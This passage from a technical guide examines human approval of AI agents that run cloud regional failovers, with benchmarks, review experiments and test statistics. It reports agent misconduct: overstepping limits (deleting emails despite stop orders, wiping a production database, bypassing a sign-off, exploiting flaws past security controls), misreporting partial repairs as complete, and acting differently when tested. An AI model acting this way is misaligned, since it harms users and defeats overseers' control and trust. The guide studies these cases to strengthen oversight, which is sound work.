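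AWS's *Region switch plan execution block sample policy* would be a poor model for the executor's permissions. It is for plans that run other plans, and it grants permission to update a running plan, including switching it to ungraceful mode.

The executor should also specify the mode every time it starts a plan. The mode is optional in AWS's *StartPlanExecution*, and the sample command in AWS's launch announcement omits it. An approver who doesn't know the mode can't tell whether the database step will wait for region B to catch up or abandon the missing payments.

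Cutover, which sells software for managing recovery procedures, describes its similar integration with Region switch, which checks a plan's readiness, starts the plan, follows its progress and handles its approval steps. This suggests that the connections in the design are practical, but it doesn't show whether an agent would choose the right plan.

### The payments service's timeline

The table applies these choices to a complete failure of region A.

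| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Region A fails |
| 2 | Monitoring software detects the failure |
| 5 | The agent proposes a failover; the executor starts the plan in ungraceful mode; region B begins adding servers; the alerting software contacts two approvers |
| 10 | One approver opens the request; if neither has, the alerting software contacts two more people |
| 11 | The servers are ready, and the plan reaches the approval block |
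| 15 | The approver accepts a loss of up to 60 seconds of payments |
| 15–19 | Code in region B fences region A and checks the fencing and the lag; Aurora fails over; the routing switches send customers to region B |
| 19–22 | Test payments confirm that the service works |

The approval must arrive by minute 23 to meet the RTO, so the company sets a 12-minute time limit on the approval block. If the approver declines, region A stays open and staff remove the extra servers.

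The four minutes for fencing, failover and redirection may be too few. AWS's database guide says that the new primary typically takes over "within a few minutes", while its general recovery guidance gives a more precise figure of under a minute. The timeline has eight minutes to spare, but the company should still measure this stage in a drill. Region switch counts recovery time from the start of the plan, so it would report about 17 minutes for this outage, although customers had waited 22. The company should add the first five minutes to the reported figure.

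Suppose instead that the check after fencing finds a lag of 90 seconds. The plan pauses with both regions closed, and the approver has to choose between accepting the larger loss and waiting for region A. If nobody expects region A back soon, accepting the loss may be the better choice, but the approver has to explicitly approve it because the original approval covered only 60 seconds.

The company can take more time over failback. It runs the plan again in graceful mode, with a switchover that loses no payments, and requires two approvals before fencing region B. If an approver doesn't answer, the plan pauses and region B keeps serving customers.

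## Preparing the approval request and getting a real review

In the payments company's timeline, an approver opens the request ten minutes after region A fails and answers five minutes later. She may have been asleep when her phone rang, and her answer can cause customers to lose their payment records. Those five minutes are worthwhile only if the request contains enough information for her to judge the failover and she does so instead of relying on the agent's judgment.

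### A complete request for the payments service

Suppose region A fails at 02:00 and the approver's phone shows "Approve failover?" above two buttons. She can't tell from this which database would become the primary, how many payments the company would lose, or how long she has to answer. Searching several monitoring pages to find out could easily use up her five minutes, and it would be much quicker to trust the agent and approve.

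The table shows a complete request, sent at 02:05. All its details are invented, and the last column gives the origin of each item.

| Item | What the approver reads | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Fence region A, promote database copy B-2 and send all customers to region B. Ungraceful mode: the plan does not wait for missing payments. | Stored plan |
| Already under way | Region B is adding servers and should have 30 by 02:11. | Orchestrator |
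| Diagnosis | Region A has lost its storage. | Agent |
| Evidence for | Test payments from all four outside locations have failed since 02:00. Storage tests fail in all three zones. | Monitoring software |
| Evidence against | Engineers finished a network change in region A at 01:58. The provider's status page shows no storage fault. | Change records, status page |
| Data loss | About 20 seconds of payments, or 400 payments. The loss is not growing, because region A has stored nothing since 02:00. The plan stops if the loss exceeds 60 seconds. | Monitoring software, stored plan |
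| Services affected | Payments, refunds and merchant reports, which share the database. | Service register |
| Alternatives | Wait: $5,000 a minute, no further data loss. Reverse the network change: about 8 minutes, no lost payments, no help if the storage has failed. Move to another zone: no use, because all three are failing. | Agent |
| Undo | Fencing: yes, until the promotion. Promotion: none once region B takes a payment. | Policy rules |
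| Deadline | 02:23, to restore service by 02:30. Without an answer, region A stays unfenced and the request goes to more people. | Orchestrator |

The approver can read this in about a minute, which leaves her four minutes to check anything that looks wrong. The network change deserves the most attention because it ended two minutes before the failure, and network maintenance also set off GitHub's 2018 outage. She may know that the change involved the connections to region A's storage, a fact the agent might not have found in any log.

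The line on data loss includes whether the loss is growing, because if it is, waiting loses more payments as well as extending the downtime. In this case, waiting only extends the downtime.

An approval request can misdescribe the action, so trusted code has to build the description from the action itself. In the example, the agent writes only the diagnosis and the alternatives. The company also decides in advance which readings the request must show, including recent changes to region A, so that the agent can't leave out any that contradict its diagnosis.

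### The Kiro team's triage agent

Amazon already uses an agent to prepare briefs of this kind for the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, its coding agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the triage agent responds to alarms by establishing whether a fault is real, what has broken and who is affected.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because an AI model's responses were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and the agent began to investigate. Its brief was ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. The agent had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or a change in capacity, confirmed that the fault affected customers, and recommended a next step. Each claim linked to the query that produced it. The on-call engineer read the brief and typed one sentence, which Somarouthu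 says was either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug."

The agent has 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation. It keeps only the index in its context and opens a playbook when a ticket matches it. When a judgment is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls. The team does not allow it to resolve tickets or change their severity. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only by default, and a request for administrator access returns an error. The agent also increasingly drafts code fixes, but a person has to review each one. A wrong diagnosis therefore leaves the ticket open and the production system unchanged, so an engineer still has a chance to notice the mistake.

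The Kiro agent took much longer than the three minutes that the payments company allows for diagnosis. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a similar time for an agent that investigates failures in the AI company's software build and release systems. The agent posts its first evidence-based analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, although in the fastest cases it names the cause within four. If the payments company's agent needed 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the 02:02 alarm, the request would go out at about 02:16 and the service would return at about 02:33, three minutes late.

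The company could save most of that time by calling the approver and adding servers as soon as the alarm sounds. She would then be at her computer when the brief arrived, and the service could be back by about 02:28. A complete regional failure may also be easier to diagnose than stalling responses. But both published figures come from companies that sell the agents they describe, and the speed of a diagnosis is not evidence that it is correct.

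### Approving, editing or taking the task back

An approver who reads the full request may agree with all, most, or very little of it, and she needs a suitable answer for each case.

| Answer | What happens next | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The plan runs as written | The diagnosis and the details are right | A missed mistake goes ahead |
| Edit | The orchestrator checks the new version and asks her to confirm it | The diagnosis is right but a detail is wrong | Time for the second check |
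| Take back | The agent stops and a named person runs the recovery | The diagnosis is doubtful, or the agent lacks important knowledge | The person has to pick up the work partway through |

Suppose first that the approver opens the storage results and sees that tests from inside all three zones fail. She knows that the network change affected only the office connection, so she approves the request.

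Alternatively, she may accept the failover but object to the 60-second limit, because the measured loss is only 20 seconds and a much larger loss would mean something else had gone wrong. She can lower the limit to 30 seconds. The form should offer fixed choices for these edits, such as a lower loss limit, a different healthy copy or a later start. If she had to type her correction as a message to the agent, a language model would have to interpret it, and she would need to check the whole plan again.

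AWS's Region switch accepts only "approve" or "decline", so a company using it has to put the editing form in its own orchestrator. Many products lack this kind of editing control. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and found that people could usually hand over a task or shut the system down, but had few options in between. They recommend controls that let people limit an agent's work without abandoning it.

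In the third case, the approver knows that the network change involved the storage connections. She takes the task back at 02:15 and asks a network engineer to reverse the change. If this works, the service is back at about 02:23. That is one minute later than if she had approved the failover at 02:15, but no payments are lost and no failback is needed. If it fails, she can still approve the failover at 02:23 and meet the RTO with no time to spare, but the failed attempt will have added eight minutes of outage, costing $40,000.

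If the approver declines a request without taking the task back, the outage continues and nobody is clearly responsible for ending it. The form should therefore ask who is taking over, and give that person a list of the steps that have run, the steps still waiting and the changes now in effect.

The agent also has to stop when told to. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent delete messages from her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it had deleted more than 200 emails beyond recovery by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. In another, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians on needless visits while staff tried to halt it. The payments company's orchestrator should handle the "take back" button itself and release no further steps, so that stopping doesn't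 depend on the agent's cooperation.

### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

An approver can miss a mistake even in a complete request. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can affect the first request a person sees. Approval fatigue develops with repetition, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

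Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has long asked users for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But about 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

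Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature that replaces most permission requests with an AI classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous.

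| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
| Either of the two | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

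Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but may not be the only one. Testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Even the figure for early requests is low, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own systems. The testers had no real project to protect, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. A failover approver also sees far fewer requests than a programmer and knows that each one is serious. But the approver's task is harder in one way, because the testers only had to recognise an obviously dangerous command. The command to promote region B's database is the same whether the failover is justified or mistaken, so the approver has to check the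 diagnosis for errors.

Anthropic's data from real work also supports the experiment's finding, but less strongly. Its researchers had a model grade the harm in sessions that a safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

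Neither the experiment nor the session data covers approvals during a real cloud failover, so the 60% catch rate in the payments company's cost formula is an assumption. With the formula's other inputs unchanged, a four-minute review saves more than it costs only if the catch rate is above about 46%, and the testers' rate was 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so its conclusion from the data is to remove routine approval requests and keep the important ones.

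People examine some requests more closely than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to take individual actions. Users sometimes reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found an error, but the rejections show that they often read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A failover request is more like a plan than a single command.

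### How reviewing can weaken the reviewer

Repeated requests may tire a reviewer for an evening and also do lasting damage to her judgment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person needs knowledge of the task, an up-to-date picture of the system and the habit of questioning what she reads. She maintains these by doing the work. As the agent takes over more of it, she practises less, and is least prepared when a rare failure requires her to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

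Mitchell and colleagues add that routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking, and that people don't easily switch to slow analysis mid-task. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next careless approval more likely.

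The Kiro team's engineers used to start investigating when the alarm went off. Now they review a brief of the finished investigation 13 minutes later. Somarouthu presents this as progress, and it surely is for a tired engineer. But an engineer who has spent two years only reviewing briefs may struggle to notice when one omits the real cause.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on two shortcuts that experienced programmers take with coding agents. They assume that the agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The first shortcut is fairly safe in the payments company's design, because the orchestrator runs only the stored plan. The second is dangerous there, because the readiness checks don't test whether region A has really failed. Region B can pass all of them even when the failover is a mistake.

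Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about chatbots, writing and programming. They answer several objections, including the view that better explanations from the agent would solve the problem. They accept that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor a reviewer to the agent's answer before she has formed her own. People also mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. The links in the Kiro agent's briefs help only if the engineer opens some of them.

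Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise one step in a longer plan. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much skill an approver loses, which probably depends on how often she still investigates faults herself.

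The incidents Wang and colleagues describe show how approval steps fail. An agent may skip the step, or the one operation that matters may not have one. In one case, an attacker worded a request as routine administration, and a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval required. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked. Wang and colleagues classify Amazon's Kiro incident this way, based on a report that the agent had bypassed a two-person sign-off. The Decoder, however, reported that AWS did not yet require a second reviewer.

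Finally, reviewers can start approving requests without really checking them. Wang and colleagues base this point on earlier research rather than a count of their own incidents. Their closest case is a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months without trouble. He had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes, despite 13 warnings.

In 152 of the 695 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. In another category of 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents working with high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An approval step before the action gives a person a chance to stop such failures, but it doesn't help if the person doesn't notice the problem.

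These counts cover only what journalists and others reported, so they can't show how common each failure is. They also can't show how often approvers catch mistakes, because a caught mistake would rarely appear in a public database.

### Four remedies and the evidence for them

Most remedies take time, and in the payments example each extra minute of review has to raise the catch rate by ten percentage points to justify the delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend versions of all four remedies below but give no figures for how much any of them improves a review.

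Sending engineers fewer approval requests is the best-supported remedy and takes no extra time. Anthropic's testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session, and its users push back more on plans than on single commands. The payments company already lets harmless actions run without approval and combines fencing, promotion and redirection in one request. It should also count the other requests its on-call engineers receive from agents, since an engineer who has approved 50 server restarts that week may approve the failover just as routinely. The benefit is limited, though, because even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

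**Independent readings.** The approver can compare the agent's account with measurements that the agent didn't select or summarise. The classifier's 89% suggests that a separate automatic check can catch much that people miss. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier flagged the mismatch. The payments company could similarly use conventional code to compare the request's stated purpose with its effects.

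A diagnosis is harder to check. The Kiro team's three models may produce usefully different diagnoses, but if they all use the same incomplete logs, they can all produce the same wrong one. The payments company's test payments from outside locations are a more independent check because they don't rely on region A's own reports.

The order of the information may matter too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. The payments company could show the approver the readings first and ask her to choose the most likely cause from a short list (region, zone, network or release) before it reveals the agent's diagnosis. If her choice differs from the agent's, she knows what to check. The extra step might take ten seconds and cost about $830, so it would need to catch fewer than two more mistakes in every hundred to be worth it.

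The form can ask the approver to explain her decision. An open question invites a reflex answer such as "region A is down", much as Intuit's rule for overriding a freeze accepts any justification of the right length. Mitchell and colleagues propose more specific questions, such as which assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. In the example, a good answer would be that the approval assumes the network change did not affect storage, which the approver can check with one phone call. Without evidence that written reasons improve decisions, the company should ask for a single sentence and compare drill results with and without it.

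**Planted errors.** During a drill, the company can put a deliberate mistake in the request and see whether the approver finds it. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by changing only the text on the screen. The mistake should resemble one an agent might make, such as naming a database copy that is five minutes behind or using evidence from one zone to claim that the whole region has failed. The company shouldn't plant errors during a real outage, when finding one would waste time and might make the approver distrust a correct request.

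Planting errors is a more direct way to measure the catch rate than to improve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, different duties or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing better. An approver who expects one planted error per drill may stop looking once she has found it, so some drills should contain none and others two.

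Drills give an approver only occasional practice, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. The payments company could ask each on-call engineer to diagnose one ordinary incident each month before reading the agent's brief. A minor fault leaves enough time for this, and any difference between the two diagnoses would give the engineer an example of what she or the agent tends to miss.

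## Testing the system and deciding when an approval can be dropped

The payments company assumed that 5% of its agent's failover proposals are wrong. If the true rate is much lower, the review costs more than it saves, and the company could drop the approval. Researchers have measured how often agents diagnose and repair cloud faults correctly, but mostly on faults much smaller than the loss of a region, so the company has to test its own agent.

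### How reliably agents diagnose and repair faults

AIOpsLab and ITBench, the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used for STRATUS, have lenient pass criteria. A repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. Three other benchmarks are stricter. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware faults and harmless disturbances that could mislead an agent. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps simulated customer traffic running while it checks each repair. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets faults overlap, with about six active at a time.

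| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 problems, 30 minutes each | The diagnosis satisfies a nine-question checklist; the fault is gone and the system is healthy | Both correct in 60.7% of runs |
| Incident-Arena | 20 problems, one hour each | The service stays healthy under traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent has changed nothing off limits | 64.3% of runs |
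| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults in an hour | One-third of the credit each for grouping the alerts, finding the cause and repairing it | 41.3 out of 100 |

The scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and models differ. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best on SREGym, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did best on Incident-Arena. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2026 leaderboard for a version of ITBench in which models only have to identify the cause of a fault from recorded data. Frontier models scored below 50%.

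Incident-Arena has the most detailed record of what goes wrong. Across 3,000 runs with ten models, agents typically took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with usable records, they carried out every step of the reference repair, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already fixed. In 595 runs on problems with several faults, agents made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those runs they declared it complete.

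The payments company should therefore never rely on the agent's report that a recovery has worked. Its orchestrator already runs test payments after a failover and blocks changes outside the approved plan. Paying for more reasoning would help little. Fu and colleagues found that the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per run more than doubled.

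In SRE-Marathon, the agents often grouped alerts and found causes but almost never completed a repair in time, because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. An agent that diagnosed every fault and repaired none would have scored 66.7, so even the best result included many missed diagnoses. The agents' turns lasted less than two minutes, which is closer than Incident-Arena's hour to the three minutes the payments company allows for diagnosis.

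### How far these tasks resemble a regional failover

None of the three benchmarks includes a task where an agent must decide whether to abandon a region and lose its latest records. The closest match is one application in SRE-Marathon that runs in two simulated zones with failover between them. In the main experiments, both zones ran on a single host machine.

The payments company's agent chooses among workflows that engineers have already written, so it can't leave a repair half finished as the Incident-Arena agents did. But it depends more on a correct diagnosis. When agents in SREGym misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired it in 22% to 62% of cases, partly by trying one remedy after another. A company can't experiment like this with promoting a lagging database, because it can't undo the promotion.

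Diagnosis was also weakest on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Without added disturbances, STRATUS diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, but only 17.9% of those with new kinds of failure. Claude Code managed 60.8% of the older problems and 28.2% of the new ones. The exact figures are unreliable, because there were only 13 new problems and Claude Code oddly did better on them with disturbances (48.7%). Still, one problem is directly relevant to the payments example. Clark and colleagues made a machine's disk reads fail intermittently, and every agent they describe blamed the application's error handling and didn't propose checking the disk.

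Most of these benchmarks also omit cases where the right response is to change nothing. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, only ORCA-bench fully includes them. It tests diagnosis from recorded data and has 195 cases with no fault. A company worried about needless failovers needs many such cases in its own tests.

### An engineer's account of mistaken causes

Alex Palcuie works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running and often asks Claude for help before he opens his monitoring dashboards. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. One New Year's Eve, he asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude found the faulty code within seconds, then noticed that about 200 accounts were all sending requests with exactly 22 images. It traced them to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern and concluded that this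 was fraud. Palcuie says he himself would have filed an ordinary bug report.

Palcuie trusts Claude much less to explain a cause. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for each new word. If they lose the cache, they have to process many conversations again, and the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistook this pattern for a surge in demand and recommended more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions fixed that case, but he expects the same confusion in other situations, and he warns that a new engineer would probably believe Claude's explanation.

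This is one engineer's experience from early 2026, and newer models may do better, but the payments company could face a similar problem. If region A's storage fails, customers' software will retry its payments, and traffic will rise along with the errors. An agent that mistakes the extra traffic for the cause of the errors would add servers in region A and never propose the failover. The company's tests should include this case.

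### A test sequence in four stages

The company can start by replaying past incidents. Engineers give the agent the alerts, logs and change records that were available two minutes after each fault, then compare its proposal with the cause they later established. They have to remove the incident report and any later runbook changes, or the agent can look up the answer. The set should include failures of a single zone, faulty releases in both regions and broken monitoring, because a failover would be a mistake in all of them. Replays are easy to repeat, but the agent can't run new tests in a replay or see how the system responds.

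Next, the agent can investigate live incidents without acting. It saves its proposal where the on-call engineers can't see it until they have made their own decision. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to agree with the agent, and the company would count their agreement as evidence that the agent was right. This stage tests the agent on current systems and real alerts, but may never include a regional failure.

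Drills can fill that gap. Engineers inject a fault, such as cutting the applications off from their database, and run the complete recovery with a real approver. As in SREGym, they can add harmless disturbances, such as restarts of unrelated servers, and hide the fault-injection software from the agent. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could find that software and switch it off.

AI can help prepare the drills. In a session transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS's Nereida Woo and Hans Nesbitt used one agent to inspect a server and suggest ways it might fail, and another to write the tests. They also turned reports on past incidents into tests that check whether the fixes work. They claim this can cut preparation time by up to 90%, but present no independent measurement. An engineer should review every generated test, since a badly written one could cause a real outage.

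Finally, the company can allow limited live use, starting with one reversible action on one service during working hours. The orchestrator should still request approval in a random tenth of cases, so the company can keep comparing the agent's proposals with an engineer's judgment. The company should extend the permission to nights or other services only after reviewing the results.

### What to measure

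Each stage contributes to five measures. Four of them supply quantities for the earlier cost formula.

| Measure | Calculation | Quantity in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | Wrong failover proposals ÷ all failover proposals | p |
| Missed failovers | Failures that needed a failover but produced no timely proposal ÷ all failures that needed one | None |
| Errors caught | Wrong proposals that approvers stopped ÷ wrong proposals they reviewed | d |
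| Right proposals refused | Right proposals that approvers refused ÷ right proposals they reviewed | f |
| Recovery time | Time with a review − time without one, in matching drills | t |

The formula has no term for missed failovers, because an approver can't review a proposal that the agent never makes. The company still has to count them. An agent that never proposes a failover makes no wrong proposals, but every regional failure then lasts until a person notices and takes over.

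Engineers should judge each failover the agent proposes by what they later learn about the fault, because neither an approval nor a successful recovery proves that the company needed the failover.

To measure how much a review delays recovery, the company should run the same simulated fault with and without one, at different times of day, and record the slowest results as well as the median. If preparation runs alongside the review, the delay should be close to the planned four minutes. A much longer delay would probably mean that approvers are hard to reach or that the request is hard to understand.

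### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the agent makes no wrong proposals in its trials. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because even an unreliable agent sometimes gets a series of cases right. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

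| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After 60 trials without an error, the company can rule out error rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence, but it can't tell whether the true rate is 4% or 0.1%.

In the payments example, a review that adds four minutes is no longer worth the delay when p falls below about 3.8%. Showing that p is below this threshold takes 78 trials without a mistake, or about 123 trials in total if the agent makes one mistake.

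Before testing starts, the company should decide how many trials to run. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 1.8% chance of completing 78 trials without a mistake. But if the company lets it start a new set after each failed one, its chance of passing at least one of ten sets is about 17%.

The target also depends on how long the review takes and how many mistakes it catches. If preparation takes as long as the review, the review adds no delay, and only wrongly refused proposals count against it. The threshold then falls to 0.5%, which takes about 600 clean trials to demonstrate. If approvers catch only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate among Anthropic's testers, the threshold rises to 16.5%, and 17 clean trials are enough.

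Those 17 trials would show that the review is poor value, but not that the agent is safe. With a 16% error rate and no review, wrong failovers would cost the company an average of $160,000 per proposal. The company therefore needs a separate limit on the agent's error rate. If the agent exceeds that limit, the company should improve the review or add automatic checks instead of dropping the approval.

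### Why the inference is weaker in practice

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will face. Suppose the company produces its 78 trials by replaying 13 incidents with six small variations each. If the agent always gets all six variations of an incident right or all six wrong, the company has only 13 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 3.8% to 20.6%.

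The error rate is harder to estimate for rare disasters. If only five of the 78 trials involve the loss of a whole region, completing them all without error supports an upper limit of only 45% on the error rate in those cases. The drop in SREGym's scores on new kinds of failure suggests that the other 73 trials are of little help in estimating that rate. At four full drills a year, the company would need almost 20 years to run 78.

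The mix of cases also affects p. Suppose the company has 100 ordinary incidents for every regional failure, and the agent wrongly proposes a failover in only 1% of them. It then makes one wrong proposal for every right one, so p is about 50%. Drills that always simulate a regional failure would not reveal this, because a failover is always the right answer in them. To show that p is below 3.8% with this mix, the agent would need to handle roughly 7,600 ordinary incidents without wrongly proposing a failover.

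Conventional code can reduce that number. The orchestrator already requires test payments from several outside locations to fail before it accepts a failover proposal. If only two of every 100 ordinary incidents meet this condition, the company needs about 150 incidents of that kind without an error. It can collect those from replays and drills if they are varied enough to count as independent.

A change of model makes the old trials much less useful. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of the Incident-Arena runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. Even with a better average, a new model may fail in cases the old one handled. Fu and colleagues also found that models tend to fail differently. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Opus 5 more often changed things it shouldn't have. A company that switches models may therefore face kinds of mistakes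 its approvers haven't seen before. New tools, instructions or database arrangements can have similar effects.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Fu and colleagues cite evidence of this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they removed obvious signs of testing from their own instructions. If an agent behaved more carefully in a drill than in a real outage, its record would make it look more reliable than it is. Silent trials on live incidents help because they contain no artificial faults for the agent to notice.

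### Learning from approvers' corrections

When an approver edits or refuses a proposal, her reason may reveal a gap in the runbook, the written instructions that engineers and agents follow. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a way to use such corrections at AWS. An agent reads the runbook when a ticket opens and posts a diagnosis, typically within 36 seconds. After engineers resolve the ticket, a second process compares the diagnosis with what they did and suggests changes to the runbook. An engineer reviews every change before it goes in.

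The researchers followed a team of eight engineers for 17 weeks and 232 tickets. The engineers liked the system, and resolution times fell during the first eight weeks. The average for automated alarms was less than a day by week eight of the first phase. But times rose again in some later weeks, and that average was almost nine days in week seven of the second phase. The study also had no comparison group.

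The runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but there is no clear evidence that it became more specific or better organised. The paper reports 28 changes over the whole study, but its weekly figures add up to 49, with 28 in the first phase alone. The study shows that a team can run this process in production, but not that the process shortens incidents.

In D'Antonio and Xie's paper, the agent once suggested checking a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer removed the suggestion. They advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because it can start treating its own mistakes as correct. Engineers made fewer changes per ticket in some of the busiest weeks, so a company that wants corrections after a major outage has to set aside time for engineers to make them.

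Suppose the payments company's approver refuses a failover because the agent has mistaken retries for new demand. An engineer can add a runbook check that distinguishes the two and save the incident as a replay. The company should then rerun its other replays, since the new instruction could make the agent mistake a real rise in demand for retries. It also needs new cases that the agent's instructions don't cover because, as Palcuie found, a correction may fix one situation without improving the agent's judgment in others.

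### The dispute over agents as first responders

Boris Tane argues that agents should answer alerts before people do. They would investigate faults, fix what they can and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. Hochstein (2026) describes and disputes this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Tane has a commercial interest in the idea because he has started a company based on it, but the benefit for engineers could be large. Palcuie, who is sceptical about current agents, also hopes they will take over routine repairs, because night calls deprive people of sleep and of time they could spend preventing faults.

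Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to handle many incidents successfully. He worries about a complex incident in which they make the system worse while trying to repair it, before anyone joins in. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents kept making changes. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls, which no reasonable colleague would have done. He thinks agents will become harder to predict as they become more capable.

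Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but the Incident-Arena results make it more plausible. Tane's arrangement works only if an agent recognises when it needs help, and the agents in Incident-Arena reported nearly all their partial repairs as complete. The payments company can reduce the danger by having the orchestrator decide when to call a person. For example, the orchestrator could stop the agent from making changes after two failed repairs, or whenever test payments are still failing after five minutes, and send the engineer a list of what has changed.

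Vendors are moving in Tane's direction. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NeuBird AI has launched a product in which an agent takes charge of coordinating an incident and brings in people when it needs their judgment. The article's only evidence of the product's performance comes from the company's president.

A survey suggests that some IT teams already let AI act alone. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey in which Bob Laliberte of TheCube Research asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions.

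| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person starts | 60% |
| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

In his earlier surveys, about 20% of respondents reported autonomous actions. Trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, was still the most common barrier, named by 59.7%. The survey covered networking, not disaster recovery, and the published figures don't separate minor changes from serious ones, so they are weak evidence of how many companies would let an agent abandon a region. In the most common arrangement, a person starts the automation, which is close to the payments company's approval step.

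### Dropping and restoring an approval

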